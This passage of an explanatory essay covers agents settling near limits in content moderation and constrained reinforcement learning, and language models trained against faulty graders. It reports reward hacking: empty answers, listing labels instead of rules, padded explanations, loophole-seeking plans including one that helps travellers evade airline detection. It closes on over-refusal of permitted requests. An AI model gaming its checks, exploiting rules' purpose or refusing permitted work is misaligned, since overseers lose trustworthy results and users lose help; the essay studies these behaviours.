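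Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured a different side effect on real posts. Using 5 million political tweets by American users, they calculated what would happen if Twitter removed those that scored above 0.8 on a widely used toxicity classifier. The removal changed the mix of subjects about as much as deleting 4 of 67 topics at random. Removing tweets at random had no such effect. The distortion shrank when the researchers had a language model rewrite the toxic tweets politely instead, so removal had taken out subject matter as well as rude words. Some subjects tend to come up in angry posts, and a strict rule removes part of the discussion of them.

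The study considered the hypothetical removal of real tweets, so it does not show how people would have adapted. It does show a drawback of setting a stricter limit, the alternative Zuckerberg rejected for other reasons.

### What Meta and YouTube do in 2026

Meta no longer applies Zuckerberg's remedy in its original form. According to the change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company stopped demoting borderline posts about vaccines in June 2023. That October, it took borderline content off the list of posts it demotes for everyone. It removed fourteen more guidelines in July 2025, including those on sensational health claims and on posts by people who repeatedly break the rules.

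Meta still reduces the reach of borderline posts, but only among people who "prefer not to see" them. Its *Types of Content We Demote*, last updated in July 2025, covers sexually suggestive photos, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images. In 2018 Zuckerberg planned to reduce the reach of such posts by default and let individuals opt out.

The change may restore some of the incentive that Zuckerberg wanted to remove. A creator whose followers enjoy provocative posts may now lose little by approaching the line. In the worked example, a 10 percent cut was too mild to change the best choice. Meta has not published data on whether creators have responded.

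YouTube has kept its general approach. In March 2026, Moses described reducing borderline material as one of the four parts of its policy, along with removing prohibited videos, promoting authoritative sources and rewarding trusted creators. YouTube also continues to change individual limits. In November 2025 it announced that it would restrict more video game footage to adults, specifically scenes of torture and of mass violence against non-combatants. A researcher could test for clustering by having people rate the violence in game videos from before and after the announcement and checking whether the later ones gather just inside the new limit.

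Raters would have to use the same standard throughout, because a change in judgement can look like a change in content. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), for example, prohibited nudity appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent of what people viewed on Instagram to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the increase to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

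## Checking a trained policy against its cost limit: constrained reinforcement learning

Clustering is much easier to study in simulated robots than on a social media platform, where an observer has to guess how close each post is to breaking a rule. The designer sets the robot's limit as a number, the simulator counts every violation, and anyone with a computer can train the same robot without the limit to see how it would behave.

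In reinforcement learning, a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and gradually changes its policy to get more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also counts the things the designer wants the agent to avoid. This count is called the cost, and it has a set limit.

### Reward, cost and the price of the limit

Researchers call this problem a constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current situation and the agent's action.) The agent has to find the policy π that solves

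maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here J_r(π) is the expected total reward in an episode (one attempt at the task), J_c(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost limit. The limit applies to the average over many episodes, so a single episode can exceed it.

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formulation for safety research. They tested it on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of tasks in which simulated robots drive to goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each time step in which the robot acted unsafely, such as by entering a danger zone, added 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the cost limit was 25, so the robot could act unsafely in an average of 2.5 percent of steps.

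A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that nobody knows in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They also argue that below some level, reducing the cost further does not make a system meaningfully safer. Where further reductions would improve safety, a cost limit gives the agent no incentive to make them.

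The cost also includes only what the designer chose to count. In the easier version of the goal task with hazards, a fragile vase stands on the floor, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so a robot could hit it in every episode and still have a cost of zero.

Many training methods turn the limit into a price. They train the agent to maximize

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of reward that the agent loses for each unit of cost. After each round of training, the program raises λ if the average cost was above d and lowers it, though never below zero, if the average cost was below d. At the optimum, λ equals the extra reward that the agent could earn if the limit were one unit higher. If the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero.

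For example, an agent with a cost limit of 25 might have a safe policy that earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 10 and a risky policy that earns a reward of 30 at a cost of 50.

| Policy | Reward | Cost | Reward minus charge, λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Risky | 30 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The agent does best by always running the risky policy when the penalty weight is below 0.5, and always running the safe one when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both policies and any mix of them are equally good.

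*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) defines a mixture policy as one that picks a policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. If the agent picks the risky policy with probability p, its average cost is 10 + 40p, which reaches the limit of 25 when p is 0.375. Its average reward is then 10 + 20 × 0.375 = 17.5, the most it can earn within the limit. Raising the limit to 26 would allow a p of 0.4 and a reward of 18, which is 0.5 more, as the multiplier predicts.

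In 37.5 percent of episodes the agent incurs a cost of 50, twice the limit, and in the rest it incurs 10. The average cost is therefore 25, exactly at the limit, but a histogram of single episodes would show nothing near 25. The clustering would appear only in a comparison of the average costs of many trained agents.

### Why the best policy uses the whole budget

Fan and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any task with a finite number of situations and actions, as long as some policy obeys the limit and every policy with the highest possible reward breaks it.

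The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that the best permitted policy, A, has a cost below d. Let B be a policy with the highest possible reward, ignoring the limit. The theorem assumes that no such policy obeys the limit, so B's cost is above d. A does obey the limit, so its reward must be lower than B's.

Now let the agent run B with a small probability p and A the rest of the time. Its average reward is higher than A's for any p above zero. Its average cost is higher too, but stays within the limit as long as

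p ≤ (d − cost of A) ÷ (cost of B − cost of A)

Because A has slack, the right-hand side is above zero, so some mixture is both permitted and better than A. This contradicts the assumption that A was the best permitted policy, so the best permitted policy must have no slack. In the two-policy example, the right-hand side is (25 − 10) ÷ (50 − 10), or 0.375.

The agent can combine A and B without choosing between them at the start of an episode. Fan and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any blend of two policies' frequencies also belongs to some single policy that randomizes its actions, so that policy has the blended reward and cost.

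The factories in the earlier example stopped at the limit because each unit of emissions was worth something to them. The theorem holds even if reward doesn't rise steadily with cost, because the agent can mix any two options to get every combination of average reward and cost on the straight line between them.

The result is harder to apply to neural networks, which may be unable to represent every mixture. If the agent in the example could run only one of its two policies, its best permitted choice would be the safe one, which leaves 15 units of slack. Fan and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the best permitted policy that the network can represent earns as much as the best permitted policy of any kind. Even then, the theorem applies only to the best policy, and training may stop at a worse one.

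### What trained agents do

Ray and colleagues trained agents on 18 Safety Gym tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a widely used training method called PPO, came close to obeying the cost limit. Its average excess over the limit was 2.6 percent of plain PPO's, but its reward was only 24 percent of plain PPO's. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which recalculates the penalty from scratch at each update, earned 78 percent of plain PPO's reward but had 59 percent of its excess.

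These averages can't show clustering because the measure of excess is zero for any agent within the limit. An agent with a cost of 24.9 gets the same score as one with a cost of 5. Some of the lost reward also comes from weaknesses in the training method rather than from the safety requirement itself. Four-legged robots trained with PPO-Lagrangian got almost no reward because the method had little success in teaching them to walk safely at all.

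*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives more informative figures for eight constrained methods on 26 tasks, reporting each agent's cost as a multiple of the limit. Agents trained with plain PPO had costs between 1.3 and 38 times the limit, so the limit should have been binding on every task.

The 208 costs do not cluster just inside the limit, and 91 of them exceed it. Seventeen are between 0.8 and 0.9 times the limit, 14 are from there up to the limit itself, and 11 are in the next tenth above it. The data show neither the tall bar just below the limit nor the gap just above it that an economist would expect.

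Some of the very low costs probably reflect failure rather than caution. When a four-legged robot had to push a box, all eight methods produced costs of almost zero, but none earned more than a third of plain PPO's reward. A robot that has not learned the task may not travel far enough to meet many hazards.

Newer results are much closer to the limit. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) compared 12 methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the average costs for four of them: PPO-Lagrangian; a version that controls the multiplier more smoothly (PID); EPO, which uses a separate network to set penalties for exceeding the limit; and their own method, CSPO.

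| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | EPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, running | 24.3 | 25.3 | 13.9 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid, running | 25.5 | 26.4 | 13.1 | 18.0 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 24.6 | 24.2 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
| Hopper, running | 22.6 | 21.4 | 12.1 | 7.1 |
| Swimmer, swimming | 30.5 | 24.7 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Car, pressing buttons | 25.8 | 32.7 | 24.2 | 23.4 |
| Car, reaching goals | 26.8 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 24.0 |
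| Point robot, pressing buttons | 24.1 | 24.0 | 24.3 | 24.4 |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 22.0 | 25.1 | 24.6 | 23.7 |

PPO-Lagrangian and PID each finished within 10 percent of the limit on seven of the nine tasks, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian did not finish within 10 percent of the limit on any of what appear to be the same nine tasks.

Part of the difference probably comes from how the teams averaged their results. Belouadah and colleagues averaged the last 100 rounds of training across five runs, after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This smooths out swings that would be visible in a short evaluation. The teams also used different software, and the settings may have differed. The evidence for clustering is therefore good for long-run averages but weak for a policy at any one moment.

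Using more of the allowed cost did not always bring more reward. On the hopper task, CSPO earned about 1,692 at a cost of 7.1, while PID earned 1,579 at 21.4. On the half-cheetah task, PID earned more, with 2,798 at a cost of 24.2 against CSPO's 2,008 at 15.5. These results are consistent with the theorem, because an agent at the limit can still earn less reward than the limit allows.

*Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that its method matched the specified cost in every Safety Gym task tested. In its training curves, reward rose sharply at first, while the penalty was low, then fell as the penalty grew, and recovered as the agents learned to earn more reward at the permitted cost.

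A cost exactly at the limit can also be an artefact of the simulator. *OmniSafe* (2023), which describes a software library for this research, reports costs of exactly 25.00 for some methods that end an episode once the agent reaches its cost limit. Had the episode continued, the agent might have reached a cost of 60. An analyst should therefore check whether episodes ended early before treating a cluster of costs at the limit as evidence of a learned policy.

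### Methods that settle well inside the limit

Fan and colleagues trained a point robot to reach goals with two methods, CRPO and ESPO, and both settled well inside the cost limit. CRPO switches between improving reward and reducing cost depending on whether the agent is within the limit. ESPO weighs the two aims by how much they conflict.

CRPO and ESPO more likely stopped short of the limit because of how they work than because of the task. On the same task, the eight methods that Ji and colleagues tested finished at 0.73 to 1.50 times the limit, and four of them were within about 10 percent of it. A rule that only checks whether the agent is within the limit treats policies with costs of 5 and 24 the same, so it doesn't direct the agent to use the rest of its budget. Only one task was tested, so it's unknown how often CRPO and ESPO stop short on others.

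Fan and colleagues wanted to eliminate this slack. Their method, Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient, splits each change to the policy into two parts. One raises reward while leaving cost roughly unchanged. The other moves the cost towards the limit, at a strength proportional to the remaining gap. It lowers the cost if the agent is over the limit and deliberately raises it if the agent is under.

In the experiment, the method earned more reward than CRPO and ESPO and stayed closer to the limit. Staying closer is an advantage if the cost captures everything that matters and the limit is in the right place. If the cost omits some harm, as in the vase example, the method removes slack that might have protected against it.

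A policy that is below its cost limit cannot always gain more reward by using the rest of its budget. Fan and colleagues show that a small increase in cost brings more reward only if the changes to the policy that raise cost also tend to raise reward. For example, a robot that has stopped in a danger zone incurs cost without getting any closer to its goal.

They measure slack as the absolute difference between an agent's cost and the limit, and say that, as far as they know, no earlier work had explicitly reported it. Readers could already calculate it from the results Ji and colleagues published in 2023, which give costs as multiples of the limit. Those multiples also show whether an agent is over or under the limit. The absolute difference doesn't, because with a limit of 25 it is the same for costs of 23 and 27.

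### Swinging across the limit during training

During training, an agent's cost often swings above and below the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) attributes this partly to the multiplier. When the agent is over the limit, the multiplier rises until the agent becomes safe. The multiplier then falls, reward begins to outweigh cost, and the agent goes back over the limit.

The two-policy example shows the cycle in its simplest form. Suppose that λ starts at 0.42 and that, after each round, the program raises it by 0.01 for every unit of cost above 25 or lowers it by 0.01 for every unit below. The agent always uses whichever policy is better at the current λ.

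| Round | λ | Policy | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | Risky | 50 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 0.67 | Safe | 10 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.52 | Safe | 10 | −0.15 |
| 4 | 0.37 | Risky | 50 | +0.25 |
| 5 | 0.62 | Safe | 10 | −0.15 |
| 6 | 0.47 | Risky | 50 | +0.25 |
| 7 | 0.72 | Safe | 10 | −0.15 |
| 8 | 0.57 | Safe | 10 | −0.15 |

After eight rounds λ is back at 0.42 and the cycle repeats. The agent has run the risky policy in three of the eight rounds, or 37.5 percent, and its average cost is exactly 25. But the policy in any single round has a cost of either 10 or 50. A designer who saves the policy after round 6 gets an agent with a cost of 50 in every episode, twice the limit, even though the average over training meets the limit exactly.

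Real agents change more gradually, but averages can mislead in the same way. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a training run with large swings can have the same average cost as a steady one. To check a trained policy, an inspector should therefore run new episodes with the exact version the designer intends to use.

Liu and colleagues suggest a second cause. An agent learns to predict the reward its actions will bring, and if it has trained mostly outside the limit, its predictions may be unreliable when it first gets inside. When the agent's predicted cost is over the limit, their method searches nearby actions for one with a lower predicted cost and trains the agent towards it. In their experiments, this reduced violations and swings, and rewards were similar or better.

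Another approach is to adjust the multiplier with PID control, a standard engineering method that uses the size of the excess, how much has built up over time and how fast it is changing. Ji and colleagues found that this reduced the time agents spent far over the limit, while earning rewards similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. CPO's costs also fluctuated less than PPO-Lagrangian's.

CSPO adds an extra correction whenever the agent is over the limit. The correction is gentler where a small change in the policy has a large effect on cost, so that the agent doesn't overshoot. Recovery takes longer there. On the humanoid task, agents needed an average of 6.2 rounds to get back within the limit where cost was most sensitive to policy changes, compared with 2.3 where it was least sensitive.

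### The price of staying further inside

A steadier agent can still settle exactly at the limit, and the cost of its risky episodes can still be far above it. Preventing either outcome usually requires giving up some reward. We can use the two-policy example to compare several rules.

| Rule | Share of risky episodes | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 37.5% | 17.5 | 25 |
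| Average cost at most 20 | 25% | 15 | 20 |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 5% | 11 | 12 |
| Average of the worst tenth at most 25 | 3.75% | 10.75 | 11.5 |
| Early penalty, α = 0.5 | 33% | 16.6 | 23.2 |

The simplest remedy is to train with a lower limit. With a multiplier of 0.5, lowering the limit by five units, from 25 to 20, reduces reward by 2.5 units. The agent then settles exactly at 20, so the cluster moves to the new limit, but the gap below the original limit can absorb errors. Risky episodes become rarer but no less severe.

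A designer can tighten a limit only as far as some policy can still satisfy it. In the example, no policy has an average cost below 10. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that one policy satisfies the constraint by a margin on every task the agent might face. Their method starts with such a policy and gradually mixes in others that earn more reward, aiming to stay within the limit throughout.

*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the strictest possible limit, zero, for the ten existing methods it compares against. Costs in these tasks cannot be negative, so an average of zero would require every episode to have zero cost. The study also reports the probability that an episode is safe, which average cost does not show. An agent with an average cost of 1 might have a cost of 1 in every episode, or 100 in one episode out of a hundred and 0 in the rest.

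A rule can also limit high-cost episodes directly. Ray and colleagues mention limits on the probability of such an episode and on the average cost of the worst episodes, called conditional value at risk. If the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes in the example has to be at most 25, the agent can run the risky policy only 3.75 percent of the time, and its reward falls from 17.5 to 10.75.

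The limit then binds, because the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of exactly 25. The average over all episodes is only 11.5, so an inspector who compared that figure with 25 would wrongly conclude that the limit had no effect. An analyst therefore has to look for clustering in the same statistic that the rule limits. A limit on the probability of bad episodes has a further weakness, because it counts an episode with a cost of 500 the same as one with a cost of 26.

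Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead give the agent a reason to slow down before it reaches the limit. Above the limit, their method, IP3O, charges a penalty that rises with each unit of cost. Below it, the penalty becomes a bonus for slack:

α (1 − e^(−slack/α))

The bonus grows quickly at first and then levels off at α, so the agent gains little by staying far inside the limit. Hazra and colleagues explain why with the example of a robot that has to reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path is risky because the robot may fall in, but too large a bonus for caution could keep it from ever reaching the rock.

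The bonus also changes the cost at which the agent does best to settle. In the two-policy example, the agent gives up 0.5 in reward for each unit of slack. Hazra and colleagues multiply both the penalty and the bonus by 20 in their experiments. With that weight and an α of 0.5, the agent gains from more slack until it has about 1.8 units, so it settles at a cost of 23.2 and earns a reward of 16.6. With an α of 0.1, it settles at 24.6 and earns 17.3, but a much smaller error would put it over the limit.

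Their experiments show the same trade-off. On two running tasks, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased reward but caused frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 did little to improve compliance. One of their theorems states that a large enough penalty weight leaves the best policy unchanged. But they concede in an appendix that the penalty limits the reward an agent can reach, because it keeps changing the policy even when the policy is within the cost limit. The two-policy example is consistent with the appendix.

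Starting the penalty early does not guarantee compliance. An older method, IPO, uses a penalty that grows without bound as an agent approaches the limit from inside. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, IPO finished over the limit on eight of the nine tasks. They note that IPO must start from a policy that already obeys the limit, which an untrained agent may not have.

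## Checking language models trained against automatic graders

The simulated robots had a numerical cost limit, so it was possible to measure how far below it a policy finished. Automatic graders of language models often report only whether an answer passed. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The model gets a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

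Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty graders and describe a common training method. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets the score

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

where r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight answers pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all eight pass, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

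A pass-or-fail grader doesn't pull answers towards its limit, because an answer that barely passes earns the same reward as an excellent one. By contrast, a factory gains from each extra unit of emissions up to the limit, and the theorem that the best policy uses its whole cost budget depends on a similar gain. With a pass-or-fail grader, "just inside the limit" can only mean the passing output that is easiest for the model to come up with, which isn't necessarily the shortest.

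Models trained against automatic graders sometimes end up producing almost nothing. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers trained models on maths problems with a language model as the judge. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the models learned to submit empty answers, which the judge accepted. In another study, 94 percent of outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

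A model can exploit a grader's error only if it comes across the error often enough and is reliably rewarded for it. In one set of arithmetic experiments, the model's accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent when the grader rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". When an error of this kind was rewarded only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that a grader's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors.

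### Listing the labels instead of finding the rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which some trains go east and others go west. The model has to find the rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". A simple grader checks only whether the answer gives the right direction for each train. A model can pass without finding any rule by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

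To catch these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and graded the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because there is no longer a train 0. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles across four levels of difficulty.

| Model | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule | Lists among the hardest 250 | Lists among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
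| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The lists appear mainly where a real rule is hard to find, as one would expect if models that can't find the rule give the easiest answer that passes. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more real rules but also produced more lists. Some lists were written to look like rules, for example by saying that a train goes east if it has one of several cars, each identified by name.

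None of the models trained without RLVR produced a list, which Helff and colleagues take as a sign that RLVR is responsible. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and because two of the three OLMo models, which did go through RLVR, produced no lists either.

Their training experiment is more convincing because it varied only the grader. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one with the simple grader and one with the grader that renames the trains. In the first copy, the scores from both graders rose together until about step 250. The simple grader's score then kept rising while the renaming grader's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. The second copy showed almost no gap. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

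### Padding an explanation to be safe

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which both an exact checker and a faulty one could score every output. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain the decisions of small programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions according to ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. The model must cite the features that determined each decision. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features those were.

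One of the faulty graders checked only whether the cited features were sufficient to determine the decision. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. This grader would give it full marks. The exact checker gives it 0.55, because it combines precision (3/8) with recall (1).

All the training runs lasted 150 steps and started from the same model, which scored 0.731 with the exact checker. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two separate runs.

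| Grader used in training | Final exact score | Features cited, start to end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Checks only that the cited features suffice | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Checks only the words "allow" or "block" | 0.714 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Misreads each feature 15 percent of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
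| Has an outdated copy of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

In the run that ended at an exact score of 0.667, the sufficiency grader gave 0.940 because the model had learned to pad its explanations. Citing the three relevant features would have been enough to pass, but a model that can't reliably identify those three is much more likely to include them if it cites eight. The extra features give it a margin inside the faulty grader's limit, much as Colombian officials left a margin by recording poverty scores of 31 when 47 would have been enough. An analyst who looked only for barely sufficient explanations would have missed the padding.

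The other graders failed differently or did little harm. The one that checked only for "allow" or "block" soon gave every answer full marks, so the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. Random misreadings weakened the training signal but gave the model nothing to exploit. The outdated rules and the language-model judge did little damage because they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

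Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues also measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations. The rate was 21 percent for the sufficiency grader and 50 percent for the one that checked only the decision. This rate, together with whether the grader was too generous or too strict and how often its rewards were all the same, predicted which kind of failure would occur.

They repeated the sufficiency experiment in ten further training runs using different software, and the grader did some damage in all of them. The damage ranged from 0.02 to 0.10 points, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and in three of the ten it was within two standard errors of zero. They could not explain why the damage was smaller than in the original runs, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. No model they trained had more than about 4 billion parameters.

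### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training against a faulty grader makes a model worse. Let p be the share of outputs the grader accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

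The left side is the correctness lost as accepted outputs shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more outputs overall.

This can happen even in a model with only three possible answers: one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected. If training adjusts the probability of each answer separately, Moya and colleagues' condition for q to grow reduces to q being above one half. If the model starts by giving the correct answer 10 percent of the time and the accepted wrong one 30 percent, the correct answer's share rises to about 12 percent, then falls to about 7 percent by the time the grader accepts 96 percent of outputs. The reward rises throughout. If the two starting shares are swapped, the wrong answer becomes less common relative to the correct one, even though the grader is the same.

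In a real language model, changing the probability of one answer also changes the probabilities of others, so the dividing line need not be one half. Moya and colleagues also assume that the grader never changes and never rejects a correct answer. Real graders often reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected maths answers, 38.5 percent of which were correct.

A second result is that a developer cannot tell from the grader's verdicts alone whether some accepted answers are wrong. If the grader gives the same verdicts on two tasks, training produces statistically identical records, even if every accepted answer is correct in one task and some are wrong in the other. Similarly, French tax returns could not show whether a company had really stopped at 49 employees. Moya and colleagues therefore check whether some of the accepted answers are correct and use the results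 to correct the training. In their experiment with a language model, correctness fell as the reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

Faulty graders do not always make models worse. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a newer set (about 105 per task). The original tests accepted many programs that failed the newer ones, which raised the training reward by 8.4 percentage points. But on new tasks, the two versions finished 0.2 points apart. The upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

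Nearly half of the 2,821 accepted programs that failed the newer tests were actually wrong. Their share stayed level from the first few steps of training through step 400, and the untrained model wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Someone who examined only the trained model might blame the training for a cluster that existed beforehand, like the AMD chip that predated its export limit. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other models, but all three had only about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training could still give different results.

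### Loopholes in simulated regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether training also leads models to find gaps in laws and contracts. Their benchmark, SocioHack, has 72 simulated settings. For 32 of them, they took real rules, such as US drug-patent law and airline ticket conditions, and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. Another 20 use invented regulations with planted loopholes, and the last 20 use the same invented regulations in fictional worlds.

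The model reads the rules and the simulator's scoring system, then writes a group of plans in ordinary language. It isn't shown the simulator's list of possible actions or their effects. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions, works out the consequences and scores the outcome.

After each round, the system writes a patch against every successful exploit and adds it to the rules the model sees next. A plan that violates a patch earns no reward. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.

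Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. Liu and colleagues compared the trained model's results in the 32 historical settings with those of three methods that could generate as many plans as it did but left the model's parameters unchanged.

| Method | Known loopholes found | Exploits that matched a known loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 61% | 91% |
| Sampling many plans at once | 54% | 84% |
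| Evolutionary search | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting with the patches | 43% | 79% |

Before this training, the model found 54 percent of the loopholes when it wrote enough plans, so the training added only about 7 percentage points. The loopholes are also on the public record, so descriptions of them may have been in the model's pretraining data. In the drug-patent setting, the patches followed the order of the real reforms of 2003 and 2013, which could have come from that data as easily as from the model's search.

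Training had no lead over the other methods on the planted loopholes, where memory should help less. It found 52 percent of them in both the invented regulations and the fictional worlds. Evolutionary search matched that in the regulations, and sampling many plans found 61 percent in the fictional worlds. A model trained on the historical settings did better on both sets than a model trained directly on those sets, by more than 15 points at its best checkpoint. That suggests some of the skill carries over, although choosing the best checkpoint probably makes the improvement look larger than it is.

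The airline setting gives one point for each dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The trained model's plan used hidden-city tickets, where a traveller books a cheaper flight that connects through the real destination and skips the last leg. It also advised travellers to take only hand luggage and not to link their frequent flyer accounts to such bookings. The advice about accounts helps only because the airline can suspend them. Since the plan both exploits a gap in the pricing and helps travellers avoid getting caught, "technically compliant" describes it too favourably.

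Patching made the exploits less profitable, but the model kept searching for them. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five settings, where the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes. By the last round, no plan passed in four of the settings. But later plans often kept the same scheme and reworded it to fit the patches, because many patches banned a visible feature of an exploit rather than what made it work. Scoring penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but barely changed how many known loopholes the model found.

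Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether each plan matched a real amendment. Liu and colleagues checked 100 of its verdicts against human labels, and 93 agreed. The two human annotators agreed on only 83 percent of the cases, so a third settled the rest. The judge sometimes gave credit to a plan that merely did what the amendment required. It might also accept broad plans too easily, and the airline plan alone matched nine of the ten amendments. The same model simulated the consequences and judged the matches, so misreading a rule could affect both.

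SocioHack is good evidence that models can find ways round a rule's purpose when the reward favours doing so, but weaker evidence that training gives them this ability. It also does not measure how close a plan is to breaking a rule. The plans are more like Indonesia's eight-passenger motorcycle than a chip whose performance is 1.3 percent below the export limit.

### Caps on length, time and score

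Some graders have a numerical cutoff. A designer might limit answers to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), stop programs after two seconds, or accept any essay that scores at least 70 out of 100. An analyst can then measure how far each output is from the cutoff.

Whether outputs cluster just inside a threshold depends on what the model gains or loses by staying further from it. Longer reasoning often helps with hard problems, so answers could cluster just below a token limit. A slow program earns nothing extra, so run times should cluster just below two seconds only if faster code is harder to write. With a pass mark of 70, scores should cluster just above it only if better essays are harder for the model to produce and earn nothing more. In SocioHack, beating the previous best score earns a bonus, but a plan's rank also counts, so the model has no reason to stop just past the old record.

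A token limit can also create a false cluster. If the software cuts off every answer at 1,000 tokens, the cut-off answers will form a spike at that length, even if the model has learned nothing about the limit. The same thing happened to the simulated robots whose episodes ended at a cost of 25.00. An analyst should count finished and cut-off answers separately.

How the developer treats cut-off answers also matters. If the developer penalizes them, the limit is a notch, and training favors answers that finish just before it. If the developer leaves them out of training, the model receives no penalty for running over the limit. Gupta and Joshi report that penalties can act as noise in the reward, and that leaving out cut-off answers helps when the limit is low but not when it is high.

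Arunkumar and colleagues' exact reward includes a length limit of this kind and penalizes any explanation that exceeds it. In 14 of their 15 original training runs, the average explanation became shorter. In the two runs with the sufficiency grader, it fell from 65 to 57 words and from 68 to 58, even as the model cited more features. These averages are only indirect evidence about clustering at a length limit, because an average of 57 words could come from explanations that all stop just short of a limit or from a wide spread of lengths well below it. A proper test would need the length of every explanation.

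### Models that keep far from the line

Models sometimes refuse requests that their rules permit, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. In these cases, called over-refusal, the model stops well short of the limit rather than just inside it.

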